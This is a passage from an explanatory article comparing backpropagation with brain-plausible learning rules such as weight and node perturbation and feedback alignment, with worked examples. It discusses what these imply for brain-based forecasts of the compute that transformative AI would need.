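# Exact gradients and brain learning rules: do machines learn more per operation?

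## What is credit assignment, and why does it bear on brain-based AI forecasts?

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by adjustable connections, and it learns when a training program changes those connections to improve its outputs. Brains learn in a broadly similar way, through changes in the strength of synapses, the junctions between neurons. In both, an error such as a mispronounced word appears at the end of a long chain of processing, while the connections responsible may lie many steps earlier. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each connection contributed to the error. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, compares this to a chess player working out which moves lost a game.

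Modern AI systems solve the credit assignment problem with backpropagation, an algorithm that computes exactly how the error depends on every connection. Neuroscientists have long doubted that a brain could run this algorithm in its textbook form. Researchers have built many substitutes that a brain could more plausibly run. But in a survey of the field, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) found that the largest working systems still depend on backpropagation or its close relatives. Machines may therefore learn more per operation than brains do, or researchers may not have found the brain's method yet. The answer matters for forecasts that use the brain's computation to estimate how much computation advanced AI will need.

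### Learning in a small network

An example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons (A and B) and one output neuron. Every connection has a *weight*, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. A hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The output neuron also adds up its weighted inputs, but it passes on the sum even if it is negative.

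Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2. The weights into A are 0.5 and 0.25, so A's activity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. The weights into B are 1 and −0.25, so B's activity is 0.5. The weight from A to the output is 2 and the weight from B is −1, so the output is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Computing the output from the inputs in this way is called a *forward pass*.

If the right answer was 1, the output is too high by 0.5. A common error measure is half the squared difference, here 0.125. The *gradient* is a list of numbers, one for each weight. Each number is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. This network has six weights, so its gradient has six entries.

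One could find the gradient's entries by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network, but a network with billions of weights would need billions of forward passes per round of learning. Backpropagation finds all the entries in one backward sweep, which takes a small multiple of the compute of a forward pass. It starts from the error signal at the output, 0.5. For each weight into the output neuron, the gradient is this signal times the activity arriving through that connection, which gives 0.5 for the connection from A and 0.25 for the connection from B. To get an error signal for each hidden neuron, the algorithm multiplies the output's signal by the connecting weight. A gets 0.5 × 2 = 1, and B gets 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. The minus sign means that more activity in B would have made the error smaller. Multiplying these signals by the inputs gives the remaining entries, which are 1 and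 2 for the weights into A and −0.5 and −1 for the weights into B.

The same two steps serve for a network of any depth. Write $h_\ell$ for the activities in layer $\ell$, $W_\ell$ for the weights into it, and $\delta_\ell$ for its error signals. Then

$$\delta_\ell = \phi'_\ell \odot W_{\ell+1}^{T}\,\delta_{\ell+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial W_\ell} = \delta_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}^{T}$$

where $\phi'_\ell$ is the slope of each neuron's response (1 for both hidden neurons in the example) and $\odot$ stands for multiplication neuron by neuron. The term to notice is $W_{\ell+1}^{T}$: the forward weights, used in reverse.

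The network then learns by moving each weight a small step against its entry in the gradient. With a step size, or *learning rate*, of 0.02, the weight from A to the output goes from 2 to 1.99, and the other weights are adjusted in the same way. On the next forward pass, the output falls from 1.5 to about 1.24, and the error falls from 0.125 to about 0.028. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a few examples at a time, take a step, and repeat. This is *stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD, and backpropagation computes the gradient it uses. A learner could in principle obtain a gradient in some other way, so evidence that brains do not run backpropagation is not in itself evidence that they do not follow gradients.

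### Why a brain probably does not run this algorithm literally

To compute the error signal for A, the algorithm needed the weight of the connection from A to the output neuron, which was 2. A computer stores that weight in memory, where any part of the program can read it. In a brain, the weight would be the strength of a synapse, and a chemical synapse carries signals only one way, because the sending cell releases the neurotransmitter and the receiving cell has the receptors for it. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) gives this one-way transmission as the reason the forward connections cannot also carry the errors back.

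An error signal returning to A would therefore need a separate connection with its own synapse. That synapse would also need a strength of 2, and it would have to change whenever learning changed the forward synapse. This is the *weight transport problem*. *Deriving Differential Target Propagation from Iterating Approximate Inverses* (Bengio, 2020) traces it to Stephen Grossberg in 1987 and Francis Crick in 1989. According to *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible* (2019), Crick objected that errors would have to travel rapidly backward along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) points out that neurons in the cortex connect in both directions more often than chance would predict. But they do not always do so, and a return connection is of little use to the textbook algorithm unless its strength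 matches that of the forward connection.

Whittington and Bogacz treat weight transport as one of several difficulties and focus mostly on a more general one. Under backpropagation, the right change to a synapse depends on what every neuron downstream of it did. A real synapse changes in response to signals physically present there, such as the activity of the two cells it joins. A rule that respects this limit is called a *local learning rule*.

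Timing is also a problem, because backpropagation completes a forward pass and stores the activities before running the backward pass. Brains have no obvious moment when perception stops so that learning can start, and Bengio remarks that they seem to use their feedback paths all the time. In *Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning*, Bengio and colleagues (2015) add that it is unclear where the correct outputs would come from, since a brain isn't given one for each input.

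The error's sign is also a problem, because B's error was −0.5 and a neuron cannot fire at a rate below zero. B is also already using its firing to send its activity forward. A brain could get round this, for instance with separate cells for positive and negative errors, but it would need machinery that the textbook algorithm leaves out. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* lists unbiological ways of representing errors among the difficulties that recent proposals have at least partly solved, and identifies weight transport as the one that remains.

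These objections are all weaker against a looser version of the idea. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, showed that a network can learn even when its errors return through random weights. This removed much of the force of the objection that feedback weights must exactly mirror the forward ones. The objections do establish that a brain probably follows approximate gradients, if it follows gradients at all.

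### The biological anchors framework

This matters to forecasters because an influential attempt to predict AI progress relied on biology. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She asked how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, and when that much computation would become affordable, given falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms.

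Nobody could measure the training computation directly, so Cotra took the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for ways to count the computation that went into making a brain. She arrived at six hypotheses, or anchors, and gave each a probability. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind computer chips perform. The probabilities below are Cotra's, and the medians come from a 2022 summary by the research organisation Epoch AI.

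| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, feedback after months or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
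| Genome | Brain-like computation, with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% went to the possibility that every anchor is too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest of the six, and the one on which the learning rule bears most directly. Its raw value is a single multiplication. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra summarised the reasoning behind the figure: synapses fire roughly once a second, each firing is worth somewhere between one and ten FLOP, and the cell bodies are about a thousand times fewer than the synapses, so they are unlikely to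 dominate the total. Growing up takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds. Hence

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The result is uncertain because Carlsmith found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, which puts the product anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶. He also warned that his figure is an amount of compute that would probably be enough with the right software, not a count of the operations the brain performs.

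To get from this number to a forecast, one has to suppose something about how well machines learn. Let *learning per operation* mean the improvement in performance divided by the computation spent on obtaining it. The training budget for a machine is then

$$C_{\text{machine}} = k \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}, \qquad k = \frac{\text{the brain's learning per operation}}{\text{the machine's learning per operation}}.$$

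The unadjusted lifetime anchor sets *k* at 1, reflecting what Cotra described as the hypothesis that our algorithms should be "about as efficient as human learning". She did not believe this and moved her median for *k* to about 1,000, a choice she described as somewhat arbitrary. The anchor therefore appears in the table, and in many summaries, at 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ rather than 10²⁴.

Her reasons for the shift are that human artefacts tend to take far more energy to manufacture than their natural counterparts, that babies may be born with useful expectations supplied by evolution, and that artificial networks need far more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. But this is a comparison of *data efficiency*, the improvement per training example, which can differ sharply from learning per operation. GPT-3's training took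 about 10²³ FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That is only a tenth of the computation in the raw lifetime anchor. GPT-3 also fell well short of an educated adult's abilities, so the comparison does not settle the value of *k*, but it does show that a model can need a lot of data without needing a lot of computation.

Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, argued that *k* should be well below 1. Carlsmith's estimate already translates neurons into chip operations, so a further penalty for human clumsiness would count the same handicap twice. Byrnes also argued that simulating neurons is a wasteful way to run the algorithm they carry out. For example, a programmer can replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm with one line of code for a sine wave. The argument is a good one if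 the brain's algorithm is known. Byrnes conceded that nobody has discovered it, but assumed for the sake of argument that people will.

Cotra gave 5% partly because, if *k* were anywhere near 1, a training run costing some millions of dollars would have produced transformative AI by 2020, and some well-funded company would presumably have done it. She also told Filan that models had always taken longer than humans to learn a given task, and that she saw little time for this to change.

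Cotra's overall forecast, with a median around 2050, now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected it to make training about 30% more efficient each year, while later estimates put the gain nearer 200%. Algorithmic progress here means that the machine learns more per operation, so *k* has been falling quickly, whatever its initial value.

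### What the lag of brain-like rules could mean

The value of *k* depends on the learning rule, inborn structure, the quality of experience and the design of the network. A large difference between learning rules could still change *k* by orders of magnitude. Brain-compatible rules have mostly done worse than backpropagation, and there are three ways to interpret this.

Machines may have a better learning algorithm than brains. Evolution could only produce learning rules that use signals present at a synapse, a constraint computers don't have. If exact gradients help learning a great deal and brains cannot get them, then machines learn more per operation, the learning rule pushes *k* below 1, and the lifetime anchor is too high. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of backpropagation, has conjectured something similar.

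Alternatively, the brain's algorithm may still be unknown. In that case, the rules that lag are researchers' guesses, and their poor results don't show that the brain learns poorly. Byrnes had this possibility in mind: an algorithm quite unlike deep learning, simple enough for people to understand, and not yet found. Today's networks might then learn *less* per operation than a brain does, and *k* could drop abruptly once someone worked out the missing rule. Hardware may also explain some of the lag. Al Mubasher and Awad observe that AI chips are best at large, dense batches of arithmetic, which suits backpropagation, and are inefficient at sparse local updates.

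Brains may also approximate the gradient so closely that the difference hardly matters. Closeness is usually measured by the *alignment angle* between the update that a rule makes and the update that the exact gradient would make. If the feedback connection to A in the small network above had a strength of 1 while the forward weight stayed at 2, all six weights would still move in the right direction, and the alignment angle would be about 19 degrees. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) describes a model of cortical circuits in which a local rule matches backpropagation exactly under idealised conditions. The model proves that such a circuit is possible in theory, but not that the cortex contains one. If brains work roughly this way, the learning rule contributes a factor close to 1, and any large advantage for brains or machines has to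 come from something else.

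## What does an exact gradient cost, and how much is an approximate one worth?

Computing an exact gradient takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, however many weights the network has. Even a learning rule that skipped the backward pass entirely would therefore only cut the computation per update to about a third, and an update in a poor direction can easily be worth far less than a third as much as an exact one. How much less depends mainly on the alignment angle.

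### The cheap-gradient principle

The recursion in the previous section carried error signals from one layer to the layer before. The same procedure works for any program made of simple steps. Number the program's quantities $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in the order in which it computes them, and let $\bar v_j$ be the rate at which the final result changes with $v_j$. For the final result itself this rate is 1. The others follow by working backward:

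$$\bar v_j = \sum_{i} \bar v_i\, \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial v_j}$$

where the sum runs over every later quantity that the program computes directly from $v_j$. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, give a short argument for why this is cheap. Each simple step has only a few inputs, and the backward sweep visits each link between an input and a result once, doing a fixed amount of work there. The whole gradient therefore costs at most a constant times the cost of running the program. The constant depends on which simple steps the program may use, but not on how many inputs it has.

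Their example is the product of *n* numbers. For 1,000 numbers, this takes 999 multiplications. Each of the 1,000 derivatives is the product of the other 999 numbers, so computing them one at a time would take nearly a million multiplications. The backward sweep reuses the partial products from the forward run and needs 1,996 more multiplications, for a total of 2,995.

*Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces this *cheap-gradient principle* to an observation by Phil Wolfe in 1982. The constant depends on which operations one counts. Baur and Strassen proved in 1983 that it is 3 for rational functions, which use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. But Gasnikov and colleagues point out that this proof counts only multiplications and divisions between variables, so the constant for all arithmetic is different. In *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic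 Alternative to Backpropagation* (2023), Zahid, Guo and Fountas cite Griewank for a constant of 5 that also covers trigonometric functions. They adopt 3 for neural networks, as engineers usually do, and use it to prove that current versions of predictive coding, a brain-inspired alternative, cannot run faster than backpropagation.

In a neural network, the 3 is the number of multiplications per weight. The forward pass does one, and the backward pass does two, one to carry the error signal back through the weight and one to compute that weight's entry in the gradient. The small network in the previous section used 6 multiplications forward and only 8 backward, because it didn't need an error signal for its inputs. In *Gradients without Backpropagation*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022) found that a full round of backpropagation, including the weight updates, took 2.2 times as long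 as a forward pass in an image-recognition network and 4.4 times as long in a much simpler model.

Storing the activities from the forward pass also takes memory, which is often the tightest limit on training large networks. Engineers reduce the memory needed by *checkpointing*, storing only some of the activities and recomputing the rest when the backward pass reaches them. Storing every tenth layer, for example, adds roughly one forward pass of computation, bringing the total to about four forward passes instead of three.

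The same constant appears in estimates of the brain's computation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019* (2019), part of the research behind Carlsmith's estimate, Pearlmutter guessed that learning would roughly double the computation a brain model needs, because backpropagation and other well-optimised algorithms have about this overhead. The guess is sensible, but it extrapolates from machine learning to brains, and nobody has measured how much computation learning adds at a synapse.

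### What a wrong direction costs

Suppose a rule produces an update that is only roughly in the right direction. To say how much it is worth, one needs an assumption about the shape of the error. The usual one is *bounded curvature*: if the weights move a distance *d*, the gradient changes by at most *L* times *d*, where *L* is a fixed number. It follows that for any update Δ to the weights *w*,

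$$E(w+\Delta) \le E(w) + g\cdot\Delta + \frac{L}{2}|\Delta|^2$$

where *g* is the gradient. The middle term is the change one would expect if the error were a flat slope, and the last term is the most that curvature can add.

Let the update have length *s* and make an angle θ with the direction of steepest descent. The middle term is then $-s|g|\cos\theta$, so the error is certain to fall by at least $s|g|\cos\theta - Ls^2/2$. This is largest when $s = |g|\cos\theta/L$, which gives

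$$\text{guaranteed fall} = \frac{|g|^2\cos^2\theta}{2L}.$$

The cosine enters twice because a misdirected step gains less per unit of length, and because the best safe step is also shorter.

| Alignment angle | Guaranteed progress, relative to the exact gradient | Steps needed for the same guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 19° | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 2 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 4 |
| 80° | 0.03 | 33 |

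The 19° row shows the network from the previous section whose feedback connection had half the correct strength. It loses only about a tenth of its guaranteed progress. Even at 60°, a rule would need only four times as many steps as the exact gradient. For the learning rule alone to give machines a thousandfold advantage per operation, the brain's updates would have to lie about 88° from the gradient, assuming each update took the same number of operations. Such an update would be barely better than a random one in a network of 1,000 weights.

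Random updates in large networks are much worse. In a network with *N* weights, the average of cos²θ for a random direction is 1/*N*. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines between the gradient and any *N* mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, and a random direction is equally likely to be any of them. With a million weights, a typical random direction is about 89.94° from the gradient.

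A learner can still use such directions. It runs the network once, nudges all the weights at random, and runs it again. The difference between the two errors gives the slope along the nudge, which tells the learner whether to step forward or back and how far. One trial costs two forward passes and has on average a millionth of the guaranteed progress. Backpropagation costs three forward passes and has all of it. The ratio of progress per operation is

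$$\frac{1/3}{10^{-6}/2} \approx 670{,}000.$$

Averaging many trials before each update does not help much. Trying *K* perpendicular nudges recovers a fraction *K*/*N* of the guaranteed progress, so the benefit grows only in proportion to the computation. The learner saves a little by running the unperturbed network once for the whole set. Nudging every weight in turn gives the exact gradient, but it takes 1,000,001 forward passes, about 330,000 times as much computation as backpropagation.

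That last learner shows that data efficiency is different from learning per operation. It makes exactly the same update from each example as backpropagation does, so its data efficiency is identical, but its learning per operation is 330,000 times lower. A learner that makes one quick update from each example and moves on may instead learn a lot per operation but little per example.

### Learning from a single number

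The method of random nudges has a long history in both engineering and neuroscience, because it needs no backward pass at all. A synapse has to know only its own random change and one number, broadcast to the whole network, that says whether performance improved. In *weight perturbation*, noise goes directly into the weights, and the update is

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{\sigma^2}\,(E' - E)\,\psi$$

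where ψ is the noise, σ² its variance, η the learning rate, and *E′* and *E* the errors with and without the noise. In *node perturbation*, the noise goes into the neurons instead. Each weight then changes in proportion to the noise in the receiving neuron multiplied by the activity arriving at the synapse. Averaged over the noise, both updates equal the exact gradient step. The difficulty is the size of the noise around that average.

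*Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, by Werfel, Xie and Seung, calculates how much this slows learning. It uses a linear network with one layer of weights, trained to copy a second network with fixed weights, because this case can be solved exactly. When each method used the learning rate that reduced its error fastest, node perturbation was slower than the exact gradient by a factor equal to the number of outputs, and weight perturbation was slower than node perturbation by a factor equal to the number of inputs. For one simulated network, with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, node perturbation is therefore 25 times slower than the exact gradient and weight perturbation is 500 times slower. The second figure is the number of weights, as the 1/*N* argument predicts. The simulations supported this slowdown over an earlier estimate, which was the square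 root of the number of weights.

Werfel and colleagues also found that the penalty disappears when learning is slow enough. With the same very small learning rate, all three methods reduced the error at the same pace. This is because when steps are tiny, only the part of each step along the gradient noticeably affects the error, and the sideways parts average out. So the noise limits how fast learning can go. A learner that had to take small steps anyway, for instance to protect old memories, might lose little by using a noisy rule.

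This result explains a puzzling experiment. Baydin and colleagues tested *forward gradients*, a more precise version of weight perturbation. Their program picks a random direction *v* and, during the forward pass, tracks how fast every quantity would change if the weights moved that way. This gives the slope $g\cdot v$ exactly, with no need for a second run with nudged weights. The update uses $(g\cdot v)\,v$ in place of the gradient. Its *i*th entry is

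$$g_i v_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} g_j v_i v_j .$$

The entries of *v* are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, then, the first term is $g_i$ and the rest cancel.

One experiment used forward gradients to train a network with about 1.9 million weights to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard and fairly easy test. At a learning rate of 0.00002, the error fell almost as fast per step as with backpropagation, far faster than the 1/*N* argument would lead us to expect, and each step took only about 60% as long. At a learning rate of 0.0002, forward gradients reached backpropagation's best result in about a fifth of the time.

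But both methods used the same learning rate in each comparison. Werfel and colleagues' analysis predicts similar curves whenever a shared rate is low enough for the noisier method, and backpropagation could probably have learned much faster with larger steps. Their analysis does not explain why forward gradients did better per step than backpropagation at the higher rate. Baydin and colleagues speculate that the noise helped the search. They also tried networks of up to 100 layers but measured only running time and memory, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether deep networks would learn this way.

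Node perturbation looks more promising for brains, because there are far fewer neurons than synapses. In *On the Stability and Scalability of Node Perturbation Learning*, Hiratani, Mehta and colleagues (2022) found that learning time in a linear network with one hidden layer hardly depended on the number of hidden neurons, even though each extra neuron adds noise. According to the analysis in the paper's supplement, the best learning rate falls by a factor proportional to the cube root of the hidden layer's width. But the noise also makes the weights into that layer grow by the same factor, and larger weights speed up learning enough to cancel the effect of the lower learning rate.

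The growing weights are also a serious weakness. When the linear network could not reproduce its targets perfectly, as is usually the case in practice, node perturbation was always unstable because the noise kept changing the weights until they became very large. SGD did not have this problem. Hiratani and colleagues saw a similar instability in nonlinear networks that learned a motor-control task and classified images. Holding the size of the weights fixed suppressed the instability, but then the updates no longer averaged to the gradient.

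Counting neurons rather than synapses can also be misleading when a task unfolds over time. Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2022), in *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation*, found that weight perturbation matched or beat node perturbation on many such tasks. A likely reason is that node perturbation can add different noise to each neuron at every time step, while weight perturbation can keep the change to each weight fixed throughout a trial. For 100 neurons with 100 inputs each, node perturbation over 1,000 time steps searches 100,000 dimensions, compared with 10,000 for weight perturbation.

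All of these methods are slow because they adjust every weight using the same single number. Noise is more useful if neurons can compare it with something closer to them than the final error. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, 2026) used random fluctuations in one layer to estimate its connections to the next, by measuring how the two layers varied together. It then sent errors back through the estimated connections. On part of MNIST, networks with up to four hidden layers came within two percentage points of backpropagation. The test was small, but the method avoids the 1/*N* penalty because each connection gets its own measurement.

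### How many directions matter?

The 670,000 figure is for the worst case, in which the error surface curves equally sharply in every direction. If most directions are nearly flat, random movement along them barely changes the error, so the learner can take larger steps. Hiratani and colleagues make this point about networks with many more weights than their task requires.

The effect is easy to calculate for small steps. Let $\operatorname{tr} H$ be the sum of the error's curvatures along all *N* perpendicular directions, and let *h* be its curvature along the gradient. With a forward gradient and the best learning rate, the expected fall in error is

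$$\frac{|g|^2}{2\,(\operatorname{tr} H + 2h)}.$$

If every direction has the maximum curvature *L*, then $\operatorname{tr} H$ is *NL* and the penalty is about *N*, as before. If only 100 directions have curvature *L* and the rest are flat, $\operatorname{tr} H$ is 100*L*, and the penalty per step is about 100 even in a network with a million weights. Progress per operation in that network is about 70 times lower than backpropagation's, compared with 670,000 times lower if every direction had curvature *L*. The ratio $\operatorname{tr} H/L$ is one way to define the *effective dimension* of a learning problem.

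Some evidence suggests that the effective dimension of real problems can be small. *Evolution strategies* are a form of weight perturbation that makes many randomly altered copies of a network, scores each one, and moves the weights toward the better copies. A 2017 version became an alternative to standard reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. Gasnikov and colleagues note that it is mathematically the same as estimating a gradient from random nudges. They also discuss MeZO, a related method that fine-tunes large language models using only forward passes. These models have around a billion weights, so under the worst-case theory MeZO would be slowed by a factor of about a billion, making it useless. Gasnikov and colleagues suggest that it works in practice because the effective dimension is low, though they stress that this is a hypothesis.

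Fine-tuning is also a favourable test for MeZO, because the model has already learned most of what it needs through backpropagation and the new task may require only a small adjustment. MeZO's success therefore does not show that random nudges could have trained the model from scratch.

A cleverer use of the same information cannot remove the penalty in general. Gasnikov and colleagues describe a theorem about convex problems, which have a single valley. Over a wide range of accuracies, any method that uses only the value of the error needs on the order of *N* times as many measurements as the best method that uses gradients. The theorem allows exceptions when a problem has helpful structure. For example, if the distance to the solution is the sum of the sizes of the changes in all the weights, which favours solutions that change only a few of them, the factor falls to about √*N*, which is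 still 1,000 for a million weights.

These numbers limit what a brain could learn from a single reward signal. At ten FLOP per firing, Carlsmith's estimate implies about 10¹⁴ synapses. A brain that tried one random nudge every second would make about 10⁹ trials while growing up. In the worst case, those trials together would make only about a hundred-thousandth of the progress of one exact gradient step. People plainly learn more than that, so either the problems brains face have a very low effective dimension, or synapses receive much more specific information than a single number.

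### Why the exact gradient is not the best direction

The exact gradient, which the cos²θ rule treats as the ideal, gives only the direction in which the error falls fastest *at first*. That direction may point well away from the best solution. For example, suppose two weights *a* and *b* have error ½(100*a*² + *b*²) and start at *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1. The error is lowest when both weights are zero. The gradient is (10, 1), so a gradient step changes *a* ten times as much as *b*, although *b* is ten times as far from zero.

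The safe step size here is 1/*L*, or 0.01. One gradient step corrects *a* completely and halves the error, but moves *b* only from 1 to 0.99. After that the error falls by 2% per step, and it drops below 0.01 after 195 steps in all. An update aimed straight at the solution would get there in one step, but it lies 79° from the gradient, so the formula guarantees it only 4% as much progress as a gradient step. That guarantee is a minimum, and a rule that uses information about curvature can do far better.

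In a comparison by Gasnikov and colleagues, running a program once gives a single number, the error. Backpropagation takes a small multiple of that computation and gives the gradient, which has *N* numbers, one for each parameter. A full table of curvatures has *N*² entries and takes about *N* times as much computation as the gradient, which is why engineers rely on gradients for large networks. A brain could do better if its synapses had a substitute for curvature that took little computation, such as scaling each synapse's changes by the uncertainty in its strength.

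In practice, the exact gradient is exact only for the examples used to compute it, so a brain's approximation adds error to a signal that would be noisy anyway. In the analysis by Werfel and colleagues, even the exact method needed a learning rate below 2/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of inputs, because the gradient for one example differs from the average over all of them. With 20 inputs, the limit is about 0.09.

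Exact gradients do have a further advantage that the angle does not measure. *Accelerated* methods combine the current gradient with earlier ones, so that the learner builds up speed in directions that keep proving useful. For convex problems, Gasnikov and colleagues give the remaining error after *k* steps as at most

$$\frac{LR^2}{2k} + \delta \quad\text{for ordinary descent,}\qquad \text{and about}\quad \frac{LR^2}{k^2} + k\delta \quad\text{for accelerated descent,}$$

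leaving out constant factors in the second case. Here *R* measures the distance to the solution and δ measures the inaccuracy of the information the learner receives at each step. Acceleration makes the first term shrink much faster, but inaccuracies now build up with every step. A learner with exact gradients can use the faster method freely, while one with rough gradients has to hold back. Neural networks are not convex, so this is only a guide to how they behave. It does suggest that comparisons using plain SGD, such as the one by Baydin and colleagues, may understate what an exact gradient is worth.

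## How well does learning work when errors return through random or separately learned connections?

Small networks learn well when errors return through fixed random connections, but large ones learn well only if the return connections roughly match the forward ones. In simulations, a network can learn this match without reading its own weights. Like backpropagation, the methods in this section send each neuron its own error signal, but they use different connections to carry it. The random-nudge methods in the previous section instead send every synapse the same number.

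### Feedback alignment

Backpropagation multiplies error signals by the transposed forward weights. *Feedback alignment*, the method of Lillicrap and colleagues mentioned in the first section, replaces those weights with a matrix $B$ of random numbers that never changes:

$$\text{backpropagation: } \delta_\ell = \phi'_\ell \odot W_{\ell+1}^{T}\,\delta_{\ell+1} \qquad \text{feedback alignment: } \delta_\ell = \phi'_\ell \odot B_{\ell+1}\,\delta_{\ell+1}$$

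The rest of the algorithm stays the same. The weights into the output layer need no feedback matrix, because the error is computed at that layer.

This removes weight transport, but not the problem of representing positive and negative errors, which the first section described.

At the start of training, random feedback contains no information about how a hidden neuron affects the output. The hidden layer's error signals are therefore about 90° from the correct ones, and by the cos²θ rule, an update at that angle isn't guaranteed to make any progress. But Lillicrap and colleagues found that the angle soon shrinks. Since the feedback matrix $B$ is fixed, the forward weights must be aligning with it.

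*Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2014), an early version of the work, explains this with a linear network of one input, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. The weight into the hidden neuron is *u*, the weight from it to the output is *v*, and the feedback weight is 1. If the input is always 1 and the right answer is 1, the network has to reach *uv* = 1.

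Suppose the network starts at *u* = 0 and *v* = −0.5. The output is 0, which is too low. Backpropagation would lower *u*, because *v* is negative. Feedback alignment raises *u*, because the feedback weight is positive, which makes the output worse. But the hidden neuron is now active and the output is still too low, so the ordinary update raises *v*. With small steps, *v* reaches zero when *u* reaches 1. After that *v* is positive, the feedback has the right sign, and the network settles at about *u* = 1.52 and *v* = 0.66. The shortfall in the output grows from 1 to 1.19 before it disappears. If the feedback weight had been −1, the same process would have kept *v* negative.

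The same thing happens with many neurons. Write $W_0$ for the weights into the hidden layer of a linear network and $W$ for the weights out of it, both starting near zero. Each update to $W_0$ is proportional to $-B\,\delta x^T$, where *x* is the input and δ the output error. Over many examples, $W_0$ therefore becomes roughly $-BM$, where $M$ is the accumulated total of $\delta x^T$. The updates to $W$ are proportional to $-\delta h^T$, and since the hidden activity *h* is $W_0x$, this equals $-\delta x^T W_0^T$. If the errors keep much the same pattern, these add up to approximately

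$$W \approx M M^T B^T .$$

The factor $MM^T$ can stretch a direction but cannot reverse it, so $W$ comes to resemble $B^T$, and $B$ then starts to work like $W^T$. Lillicrap and colleagues confirmed this order by training only $W_0$, then only $W$, and then only $W_0$ again, freezing the other weights each time. By the last phase, errors sent through $B$ had become effective at training the hidden layer.

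Feedback alignment worked well on small tasks. In a network with 1,000 hidden neurons and about 800,000 weights, it reached an average error of 2.1% on MNIST, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. It still reached 2.4% when half of the forward and feedback connections were removed at random. On a harder function-fitting task, it did better with two hidden layers than with one, so the random feedback was training the deeper weights too.

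The 2014 version also reported that the hidden updates end up closer to those of Gauss-Newton optimisation, which uses curvature information, than to the exact gradient. As the previous section showed, a direction that differs from the gradient can be better, so the alignment angle may understate how useful random feedback is. However, the Gauss-Newton result came from a linear network that started with very small weights.

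Alignment is also less automatic than these experiments suggest. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021) analysed networks with two layers of weights and found that they align with the random feedback only when training penalises large weights, a form of regularisation. This is probably because a wide network can fit its data by changing many weights slightly, which leaves the weights close to their random starting values. The penalty shrinks the contribution of those starting values, so the changes learned through $B$ can dominate.

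### Why depth and convolution make it harder

In a network with several hidden layers, the error passes through one random matrix after another, and each adds some misalignment. Suppose every feedback matrix turns the error signal 45° away from the correct direction, and the component that points away is random. The cosine of the angle between the signal and the correct direction is 0.71 after one layer and 0.71⁵, or 0.18, after five. The signal is then 80° from the correct direction, where the cos²θ rule guarantees only 3% of the progress of an exact gradient. Alignment also becomes harder to achieve, because each feedback matrix has to influence the matching forward weights through other layers that are still learning.

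Feedback alignment is also harder in convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. It requires the forward weights to fit the data and also to resemble $B$. A wide, fully connected layer has so many weights that many settings fit the data, and some of them will resemble $B$. A convolutional layer has far fewer weights, so probably fewer settings meet both requirements.

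Measurements on deep convolutional networks agree with this. Akrout, Wilson and colleagues trained two such networks, with 18 and 50 layers, in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019). Under feedback alignment, the error signals stayed more than 80° from the correct ones in most layers.

### Direct feedback alignment

One way to avoid this build-up is to send errors to every layer in a single step. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, connected the output layer to each hidden layer through its own fixed random matrix:

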